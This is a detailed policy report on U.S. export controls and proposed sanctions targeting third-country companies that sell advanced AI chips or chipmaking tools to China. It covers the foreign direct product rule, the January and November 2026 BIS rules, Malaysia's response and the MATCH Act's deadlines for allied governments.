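# Sanctions on Third-Country Companies That Sell Advanced Chips or Chipmaking Equipment to China: Design Options and Enforcement Problems

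## The supply of chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the countries outside the U.S. controls

Sanctions on third-country sellers are penalties that the United States could impose on companies based outside both the United States and China for supplying China with advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The U.S. government has restricted what may go to China since October 2022, but American companies do not make everything that China wants to buy. The machines for the finest circuit patterns come from the Netherlands, much of the memory from South Korea and the finished processors from factories in Taiwan. Traders and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia also hold American-designed chips that they could resell. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes Gina Raimondo, President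 Biden's commerce secretary, who said in December 2024 that when she set the rules she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe.

The U.S. government could respond in three ways: extend the reach of its export rules, give allied governments a deadline to match those rules, or bar the sellers from U.S. banking, markets and contracts. Which of these could work depends a good deal on what the seller sells and where it gets its parts.

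### The goods and their makers

An advanced AI chip is a processor that is used to train or run AI models and performs above the thresholds in U.S. export rules. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main control threshold is 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

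A processor as fast as the H200 sits idle when its memory can't supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the supply by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor in the same package, which lets the H200 move about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Some experts see HBM as a key chokepoint for China's own AI processors, including Huawei's Ascend series, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

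Factories build chips in layers on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay down a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and inspection machines look for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Lithography largely determines how small the features can be. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, prints with light that passes through a layer of water. These older machines still matter so much in the argument over China because a chipmaker without EUV can use them to make finer patterns than one exposure allows. It does this by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and causes more defects.

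| Company | Home country | Main products for this trade |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | EUV and DUV immersion lithography machines |
| Zeiss | Germany | Lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, deposition, etching and cleaning machines |
| Nikon | Japan | DUV lithography machines, including immersion |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography machines for less demanding layers |
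| Applied Materials, Lam Research | United States | Deposition and etching machines |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement machines |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Contract manufacture of processors, including Nvidia's |
| Samsung | South Korea | Memory, including HBM, and contract manufacture |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Memory, including HBM |

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and CSIS cites this to show that the United States does not control all the chokepoints its strategy depends on. The American position is strongest in chip design and in the machines that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell. Zeiss's optics reach Chinese factories inside ASML's machines. Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory and also buy controlled tools for their plants in China. In September 2025 the U.S. government announced that it would end those plants' standing permission to receive such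 tools without individual licences.

### What the United States has controlled since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs U.S. export controls, sets out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) which goods, software and technology need a licence. The first big package of chip controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also required Americans to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell outside the limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover them. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools; *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced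 Computing* (2024), a client note from the law firm Covington, lists eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones. The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send items under U.S. control without a licence. It also widened the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which puts a foreign-made item under U.S. control because U.S. technology, software or equipment was used to make it. A worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In August 2025 that administration let Nvidia sell China the H20, a cut-down chip, in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 it created a way for the stronger H200 to be sold there too. In November 2026 it tightened controls again, targeting data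 centres and resellers in third countries.

### The January 2026 chip-sales policy

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, which meant they would normally refuse. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, but the rule treats the same chip differently depending on where the seller ships it from. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that the sale will not divert factory capacity from them, and that its total shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers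 in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen customers who will use the chips remotely.

All of this applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial remains for re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a licensed chip must first go to the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff, before it can go to China. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the performance ranges that the tariff covers, which closely match the H200 and the MI325X. It also connects the tariff to President Trump's statement that a quarter of the value of H200 sales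 to China would go to the United States. Routing the chips through the United States may also avoid a legal problem. The U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which the Congressional Research Service had raised as a difficulty with the 15% share of H20 sales, but a duty on chips entering the country is an ordinary import tariff.

The licensed trade has been smaller than the policy allows, mostly because of Beijing. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent. U.S. licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers in all. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter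 that ended on 25 October, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors that shipments had stopped. She gave no reason. By then, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Washington treats Hong Kong as part of China for export-control purposes, so it considered those chips already in China.

An American exporter with a licence may sell an H200 chip to Tencent, while a Malaysian company that ships the same model to Tencent from its own warehouse would need a licence that BIS will normally refuse. The U.S. government can defend the difference because it can inspect and count what passes through American ports. But it will still find it harder to argue to another government that a sale endangers American security when American companies may make the same sale.

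### Three kinds of seller outside the controls

A non-participating country lacks controls equivalent to the American ones, either entirely or for a particular item or service. The term covers both close U.S. allies and countries with little or no chip industry, and the sellers in these countries have little in common.

Allied toolmaking countries have looser export controls than the United States. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for exports of some chipmaking equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types. According to CSIS, it is misleading to treat these controls as equivalent to the U.S. rules. No ally has a meaningful counterpart to the FDPR. The European Union has nothing like the Entity List, and Japan's version covers only companies involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Taiwan went further in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC,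 China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list. The allies also mostly lack an equivalent of the U.S. rule on services, under which an engineer may need a licence to do work even when no controlled part changes hands. Allied controls are looser partly because they grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, including Russia, must agree unanimously to each new item, and its founding document rules out measures against any one state. Adding an item can take up to three years. But the Dutch and Japanese governments used existing national powers to act in 2023, so the remaining gaps are also partly due to unwillingness to go further.

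A typical sale of this kind is a service contract. ASML sends engineers and spare parts to a Chinese factory to keep one of its DUV immersion machines printing accurately. If the Dutch government permits the work and no U.S. rule covers the parts, ASML has broken no law. The visit may be worth almost as much to the factory as a new machine, because lithography equipment drifts out of adjustment and wears out.

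Trading and data-centre hubs make few of the controlled goods themselves, but large numbers of chips pass through them, and their own export-control systems are limited. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A Malaysian reseller, for example, could buy servers with H200 chips, ostensibly for a data centre in Johor, and ship them to a buyer in Shenzhen. It could also keep the servers in Johor and rent their computing power to the same buyer over the internet.

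The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A separate control covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which works out at about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current industry standards.

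Malaysia has partly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply, and his ministry prepared to notify the operators of 117 approved projects while the authorities looked into alleged re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Two weeks later he told parliament that Malaysia had no proper records of who was buying the chips, and asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. The new licence requirement exempts American companies, so most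 of its effect comes from the limits he rejected.

The last kind of seller, a producer that needs no U.S. technology at all, hardly exists yet. Under the definition that BIS adopted in December 2024, a chip counts as American in origin if American machines helped to make it, which CSIS reads as covering effectively every chip in the world. A foreign tool that contains even one such chip can therefore fall under U.S. control. This could change if Chinese toolmakers become good enough to equip factories abroad, and Beijing has had a policy since 2014 of building a leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. A contract chipmaker in a third country could then equip its plant with Chinese machines and Chinese design software and sell AI processors to a Chinese cloud company. An established Japanese or European toolmaker could reach a similar position by designing the American parts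 out of its products. No one knows how soon either might happen, but a sanctions law written today could still be in force when it does.

### Punishing a breach and punishing a lawful sale

U.S. export controls apply to particular goods, whoever holds them. A foreign company comes under the EAR when it handles goods that originated in the United States, goods that the FDPR covers, or goods whose share of controlled American content exceeds a set threshold (the de minimis rule). If it ships such goods to China without a required licence, it breaks U.S. law wherever it is based, and BIS can fine it or cut it off from American goods. The Malaysian reseller is in this position because the H200s it bought are still under U.S. control when it resells them.

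Secondary sanctions instead penalise a foreign party for dealing with a target, even if the deal has no U.S. connection and the seller has broken no law that applied to it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, would normally administer them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most U.S. financial sanctions. The most severe form is blocking sanctions, under which OFAC freezes the party's property in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with it. The seller must in effect choose between Chinese customers and the American financial system. Of the two methods, only secondary sanctions could be used against the future foundry, because its goods would contain nothing American that would bring them under an export rule.

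Whether the Dutch servicer breaches U.S. export controls or makes a lawful sale that Washington opposes depends partly on how Washington writes the rules. If BIS extended the EAR to the spare parts, next month's service visit would be a breach, even if the engineers did the same work as last month. If BIS left the rules unchanged, the visit would be lawful, but Congress or the president could still penalise it.

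Some existing measures already blur the distinction. BIS can put a company on the Entity List for acting against U.S. security or foreign-policy interests, without proving a violation. The November 2026 rule goes further. Under it, whole countries that "tolerate evasion" face the threat of import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. These penalties would also affect businesses that have never shipped a chip to China.

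## How U.S. export law reaches goods made abroad

BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorises the Commerce Department to regulate exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another), and transfers between users inside a foreign country. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the department may also list foreign parties and end uses that threaten U.S. security or foreign policy, and take any other lawful step needed to carry out the act. These powers cover items under U.S. jurisdiction, but the act does not define which foreign-made items that includes. BIS has defined this by regulation, and has expanded the range of items covered several times since 2020 without a new vote in Congress.

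### From jurisdiction to penalty

An exporter first has to find out whether its item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers American-origin goods, foreign-made goods that meet the FDPR or the de minimis test, and everything in the United States, including goods only passing through. If neither the item nor the company's activity is subject to the EAR, the company has no obligations to BIS.

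Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Nvidia's H200 is subject to the EAR everywhere, even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. A seller needs a licence to send H200s to China, but normally doesn't need one to send them to a German company for its own use.

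If a company ships without a required licence, BIS can fine it or issue a denial order, which bars it from dealing in goods under U.S. control. A wilful breach is also a crime. Complying with foreign law does not excuse a company from the U.S. regulations, so a toolmaker with a valid Dutch export licence could still be in breach.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is a set of rules, each with two tests. The first concerns how a foreign company made the item and, in most versions, what kind of item it is. The second concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. A rule brings an item under U.S. control only if the item meets both tests.

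A foreign product can meet the first part if it was made directly from specified U.S. technology or software, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of U.S. technology. BIS includes testing equipment in this category, so a single American inspection machine on a Taiwanese production line can be enough, even if the finished chip contains nothing American. Since December 2024, chipmaking equipment can also meet the first part by containing a component, such as a chip, that was made in such a plant.

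In most versions, the second part depends on what the seller knew. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes having reason to know, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking who the customer is. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. One is an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor that has no factory, when the supplier would normally install such equipment for the end user.

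### From 1959 to the Huawei rule

The U.S. government introduced the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) in 1959 to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make military goods for Cold War adversaries. For sixty years, the rule applied only to sensitive goods, such as weapons and satellite parts, that used specified U.S. technology and were going to specified countries, and it caused little controversy.

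BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could go on making Huawei's chips in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to fall under the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Huawei could still have bought standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule again, to nearly any product made with the specified U.S. technology or tools if Huawei was a party to the deal, even if the product was not sensitive in itself.

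TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and stopped shipping to it in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Huawei had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. The rule worked quickly because TSMC could not run its factories without American machines and had other customers waiting for the capacity. Its total revenue still rose by about 30% in 2020. A seller that depends on Chinese buyers and cannot replace them would find it much harder to comply.

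BIS has since reused the method many times. By April 2026 the regulations contained eleven kinds of foreign direct product rule, including rules for Russia and Iran. These are the main ones for chips and chipmaking equipment:

| Rule | Introduced | Foreign-made goods it covers | Where or to whom they are going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei rule (Entity List footnote 1) | 2020 | Nearly any product of specified U.S. technology or tools | Huawei and affiliates on the Entity List |
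| Footnote 4 rule | 2022 | Nearly any product of specified U.S. technology or tools | Listed companies, mostly in supercomputing and AI |
| Supercomputer rule | 2022 | Nearly any product of specified U.S. technology or tools | Supercomputers in China |
| Advanced chip rule | 2022 | AI chips above the thresholds, and computers that contain them | China at first, now anywhere |
| Equipment rule | 2024 | The most advanced chipmaking equipment | China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo |
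| Footnote 5 rule | 2024 | A much longer list of chipmaking equipment and parts | Listed Chinese chip companies, and later other advanced chip factories in China |

BIS puts a footnote beside a company's name on the Entity List to show that the foreign direct product rule applies to it. Ordinary Entity List companies have no footnote, so a foreign supplier can still sell them foreign-made goods unless another rule puts those goods under U.S. control.

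### Counting American content

The de minimis rule is a separate test, in which the exporter divides the value of an item's controlled U.S. content by the value of the whole item. American parts and software are "controlled" if they would themselves need a licence to go to the same destination, so ordinary American screws and cables don't count.

Take a $50 million tool with $6 million of controlled U.S. content:

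$$\frac{6}{50} = 12\%$$

The usual threshold is 25%, and this applies to China. The toolmaker could include up to $12.5 million of controlled content before the tool became subject to the EAR on this ground, so a tool with $6 million is not. If the same tool were going to Iran, the threshold would be 10% and the tool would be subject to the EAR. Some goods have no minimum, which people in the field call a 0% threshold, so even a single controlled part is enough to make them subject to the EAR.

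The exporter does this calculation itself, without asking BIS first. It also has to check the FDPR, because meeting either test is enough to bring the item under U.S. export law. A tool with no American parts may still come from a factory that uses American machines.

Two groups of lithography machines already face a 0% threshold, each under its own clause. The older clause, from October 2023, covers mid-range DUV immersion machines, in practice ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when the buyer will use them to make advanced logic chips. It doesn't apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a note from the New York research firm Rhodium Group, describes the clause as a way to force the Dutch government to extend its controls to more DUV machines. If that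 was its purpose, it succeeded within a year, although BIS was also pressing the Dutch in other ways. The clause is now mostly a backstop that would apply again if either government took the machines off its list.

The other group is EUV machines and the better DUV immersion machines. U.S. officials said the dividing line was the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Since December 2024, there has been no minimum amount of American content for these machines if they contain a controlled American chip and are going to China. The December 2024 rule exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan for this group too.

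### The December 2024 equipment rule

By 2024 SMIC was using DUV immersion machines to make AI chips for Huawei, which made equipment more important to the controls than it had been in 2020. BIS found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying tools from outside the United States, and that many of these tools relied on American technology or on chips made with it. It argued that tools already restricted when they came from the United States should also be restricted when a foreign company made them with American technology. This would also limit backfilling, in which a foreign supplier takes the sales that an American one must give up.

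The test under which a single chip can bring a foreign tool under U.S. control was new. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also means the government doesn't have to trace each chip. BIS argues that American machines are so common in chip factories that a seller should treat any chip in a tool as a red flag. A toolmaker that thinks its tool is free of American technology has to resolve that red flag before it ships.

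BIS applied this test in two rules. The equipment rule covers a short list of advanced tools and applies to all of China. The footnote 5 rule covers many more tools, including some that factories also use for older chips, but at first it applied to only sixteen organisations. According to Rhodium Group, these included SMIC subsidiaries, factories and research centres linked to Huawei, and a company developing HBM. BIS later extended the footnote 5 rule to deals with any factory in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips, so the rule now depends less on BIS identifying each company in time.

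Thirty-three countries are exempt from most of this, including Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and most of the rest of the European Union. BIS says it exempted them because their governments belong to multilateral export-control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. Some of these governments had not used that authority. Germany, for example, had resisted aligning its controls with the American ones. Rhodium Group sees the exemptions as a bargaining tool, because BIS can remove a country from the list if its government doesn't align its controls. But the rule doesn't make the exemptions conditional on alignment or set a deadline for it. The MATCH Act, a bill, would set a deadline for allied governments.

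South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are all involved in the equipment trade but are not on the list of exempt countries, so their exporters need a U.S. licence to send the advanced tools to China. Any of them could win an exemption from the equipment rule by putting the same tools on its own control list and reviewing licence applications in the same way. The footnote 5 rule is lighter on South Korea, whose exporters need licences for only one category of tool, while Taiwanese and Malaysian companies need them for nearly all the listed tools. CSIS suggests that the South Korean government might be comfortable with American controls on its companies, because China would have less reason to retaliate against it than if it had adopted the controls itself.

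The exemption from the equipment rule depends on both the exporter's location and its nationality. A Japanese toolmaker needs no U.S. licence to ship an advanced tool from Japan, but it needs one to ship the same tool from a plant in Malaysia. In early 2024 ASML was threatening to move operations out of the Netherlands. The rule made moving less attractive because U.S. controls would apply in most of the places it might go. The rule also affected American toolmakers, some of which had expanded production in Southeast Asia and were selling to China from there.

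### Indirect controls on foreign sellers

Even when a foreign seller's finished product is not subject to the EAR, BIS can still influence the seller, for example by controlling the American parts before they go into the product. Suppose a Japanese company buys controlled American components, builds them into a subassembly, and sells it to a Chinese maker of etching machines. Under the December 2024 rule, the American supplier needs a licence if it knows that its components will help a Chinese company develop or produce listed chipmaking equipment, even if they make up only a small share of the subassembly. The November 2026 rule on remote access does something similar for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a covered American chip stays under control after it is built into a foreign-made server, and the de minimis rule provides no exemption.

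General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item that is subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. One company's violation can therefore create problems for many others. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach the prohibition, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of U.S. rules. For toolmakers the main risk is in servicing. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer asks for work on a machine that probably lacked a required licence, or if a new customer wants a service that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List.

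The U.S. government can also restrict the people involved. In October 2022, it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips, even if they handle no American goods. The requirement covers permanent residents and companies as well as citizens. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in most allied countries, so the restriction now puts much less pressure on a company like ASML. Companies could also avoid the restriction by keeping Americans out of the decisions. Rhodium Group reports concerns that American toolmakers had done this through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, and those concerns were one reason for the equipment rule.

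BIS can also tell a company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a licence. It can give this notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days. In November 2024 BIS used such a letter to make TSMC stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after a TSMC chip was found in a Huawei processor. BIS can issue a letter much faster than a new regulation and doesn't have to publish it. But the letter applies only to the company that receives it, so competitors can keep shipping until they receive one too.

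### What the export rules do not cover

Few chipmaking tools are entirely free of American input. To be sure of escaping all these tests, a toolmaker would have to avoid American technology in its design, American equipment in its factory, and any chip from a factory that uses American equipment. According to CSIS, even a Chinese tool with only Chinese chips would have been covered in 2024, because the factories that made those chips used American equipment. But CSIS adds that Washington did not expect to enforce the rule against Chinese companies in China, and that the practical effect would be on companies in the United States and allied countries, which have much more to lose.

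Services are a larger gap. The FDPR applies to goods, software and technology, but not to an engineer's labour. BIS has no general rule for foreign persons like the one for Americans, and Rhodium Group believes it cannot assert one. U.S. export law therefore does not apply to the Dutch service visit if ASML delivered the machine lawfully before the controls began, the engineer is Dutch, and the spare part comes from the Netherlands and has little American content.

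A small change in the facts would alter this. If the controlled American share of the part were above 25%, the part would be subject to the EAR. If the machine had reached China in violation of U.S. rules, General Prohibition 10 could apply to the repair. The engineer might also need to renew an American software key, a code that lets the customer keep using a program or machine. BIS controls such a key the same way as the product it unlocks, and a licence requirement introduced after the original sale applies to later keys as well. So BIS could disrupt some maintenance through parts and software, but it could do little about a foreign engineer who brings only tools and experience.

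### Has the rule outgrown its purpose?

Some lawyers argue that the FDPR no longer serves its original purpose, because it used to cover dangerous goods and the Entity List versions can now cover almost anything made with American technology at any stage. In 2023 BIS penalised Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. The drives were ordinary goods not on the control list, but Seagate had made them with equipment that was a product of U.S. technology. By the same reasoning, BIS could object to the sale of a French robot vacuum cleaner to Huawei.

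International law lets a state regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security and leaves it a lot of room to decide what its security requires, but the state must act in good faith. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that a government may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Critics say that Washington has come close to this with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List restrictions, including its foreign direct product rules, to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Trump administration suspended the rule that November as part of a deal in which China paused its limits on rare-earth exports, and BIS has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The critics doubt that the government would have traded the rule away if it were essential to security.

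They also rely on ECRA itself. The act covers items already under U.S. jurisdiction, and it advises limiting unilateral controls to specific security and foreign-policy interests. American courts generally read unclear statutes consistently with international law, which would favour a narrower FDPR.

BIS replies that the act makes it U.S. policy to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. China's leaders have described chips as central to their military plans, and BIS argues that a foreign tool made with American technology helps those plans as much as an American one. It also says it has calibrated the equipment rules by limiting the goods, recipients and countries involved.

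This defence works better for some rules than for others. The advanced chip rule and both 2024 equipment rules list the goods they cover, all of which are obviously connected to advanced chipmaking or AI. The Huawei and footnote 4 rules are not limited in this way, so they can cover goods without that connection, such as Seagate's drives. The criticism is therefore weaker for the measures that matter most to this trade, although claiming jurisdiction over an entire foreign machine because of a single chip is still very expansive.

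A court is unlikely to settle the argument soon. The WTO's appeals body cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked appointments to it, so a losing party can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. In American courts, a company would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers. A federal appeals court read those powers broadly in 2022, when it refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's Entity List designation for alleged forced labour. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern the FDPR, but it relied on the same clause of ECRA that lets the Commerce Department take any other necessary action.

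## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allied governments

Congress could settle much of the argument over BIS's powers by ordering the agency to use them. The most developed bill to do this is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), introduced on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. It would give allied governments a fixed number of days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend U.S. export law to equipment shipped from that country.

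BIS has already tried this idea on a small scale, with its October 2023 clause on mid-range DUV immersion machines. Its December 2024 equipment rule set no deadline for the 33 countries it exempts. The MATCH Act would set a deadline for those exemptions and leave the administration less freedom to extend them.

### From a list of tools to U.S. jurisdiction

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the procedure most clearly. It is a revised text that Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The Commerce and State departments would carry out most of the procedure, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments.

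Officials would have 90 days to identify chokepoint tools and the Chinese facilities that most need controls. A tool is a chokepoint if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and to a comparable standard. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add others under a U.S. arms embargo. Officials would also have to consider components, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If they left one of these out, they would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting it qualified.

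A facility qualifies if it is in a country of concern and makes advanced-node chips, meaning processors of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer and the denser kinds of memory. Any plant owned by a Chinese toolmaker also qualifies, whatever it makes.

American diplomats would begin negotiations as soon as the bill became law. They would ask each "allied supplier country" to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of chokepoint tools to anywhere in China, and for exports of almost anything to the listed facilities. A country would qualify as an ally if it made a chokepoint tool or component and was not a country of concern, even if it had no treaty with the United States. Malaysia would therefore count alongside Japan and the Netherlands if a factory there made a listed part.

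By day 240, officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted these controls or others with the same practical effect. If they couldn't, they would have to name the countries that fell short, and Commerce would have to control chokepoint tools from those countries and prohibit the tools' export to the listed facilities. Commerce could bring the tools under the EAR directly or restrict their American parts. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. Commerce could forbid the use of those light sources in any machine bound for China without claiming authority over the rest of the machine. Claiming that authority is the most contentious part of the foreign direct product rule.

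By the same deadline, day 240, Commerce would have to put every American-made chokepoint tool under countrywide controls. Washington would therefore be asking the Dutch to accept only what it had imposed on Applied Materials and Lam Research. That request would be easier to defend than one about AI chips, which Washington licenses American companies to sell to China.

If the president signed the June text on 1 January 2027, the allies' deadline would fall on 29 August. The commerce secretary could postpone it once, by up to 60 days, to 28 October. The secretary would first have to certify that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls, and that the delay served national security despite the risk that China would use the time to stockpile tools.

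If a country complied after the deadline, U.S. officials could lift the U.S. controls on exports from that country alone after sending Congress their evidence, but they would not have to. An allied government could therefore pass unpopular rules and still get no relief. If officials did lift the controls, they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own export controls, for example by granting licences too freely.

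The administration would keep considerable discretion despite the fixed deadline, because the bill doesn't define "the same practical effect" and officials could send their certification to Congress in confidence. An administration in trade talks with Beijing could accept fairly weak Dutch controls as equivalent, and outside experts would have no way to check. The Trump administration has already suspended one export control, the Affiliates Rule, in return for a Chinese concession on rare earths.

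### How the text has changed

The original bill singled out five Chinese chipmakers, some by name and some by reference to an earlier law. They were SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker that mostly makes older kinds of chip. The drafting copy of 27 March, from the week before the bill's introduction, differs from the June amendment as follows:

| Provision | Introduced bill (drafting copy) | June amendment |
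|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if under U.S. restrictions on 1 January 2026 |
| Tools covered from the start | All DUV immersion machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tool, and all equipment that already needs a licence for China | Tools in two main entries on the U.S. control list, plus a class of DUV lithography machine |
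| Standard for exports to listed facilities | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, standard less clear |
| U.S. content that brings a foreign item within reach | Anything above zero | Anything above zero |
| Letters to foreign chief executives | No | Yes |
| Release and reimposition for each country | Yes | Yes |
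| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The redrafting began in April, and on the 22nd a House committee advanced Baumgartner's complete replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It opens with the same findings as the June text, about AI's effect on military power and the U.S. and allied lead in chipmaking. The original bill had opened by describing export controls on chipmaking equipment as one of America's most effective defences.

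An ally that won the full extension would gain only 60 of the 90 extra days, because it would have 300 days under the June text and would have had 240 under the original bill. The narrower list of targets matters more. The original covered any plant that one of the five chipmakers had ever owned, and the plants of any company that had a joint venture or research agreement with them. It did not limit these plants to China, so, read literally, it could have covered a European chipmaker's factories in Europe if that company did joint research with Huawei. Baumgartner's June text dropped this language. Huawei's plants in China would still qualify if they made advanced chips, but Hua Hong's older factories probably would not.

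The June text still targets DUV immersion machines, although it no longer names them. It cites a lithography entry on the U.S. control list and removes one of that entry's performance conditions. This appears to cover immersion machines regardless of how accurately they align one layer of a chip with the next. The older ASML models that Chinese factories can still buy for making less advanced chips would then need licences, which officials would normally refuse.

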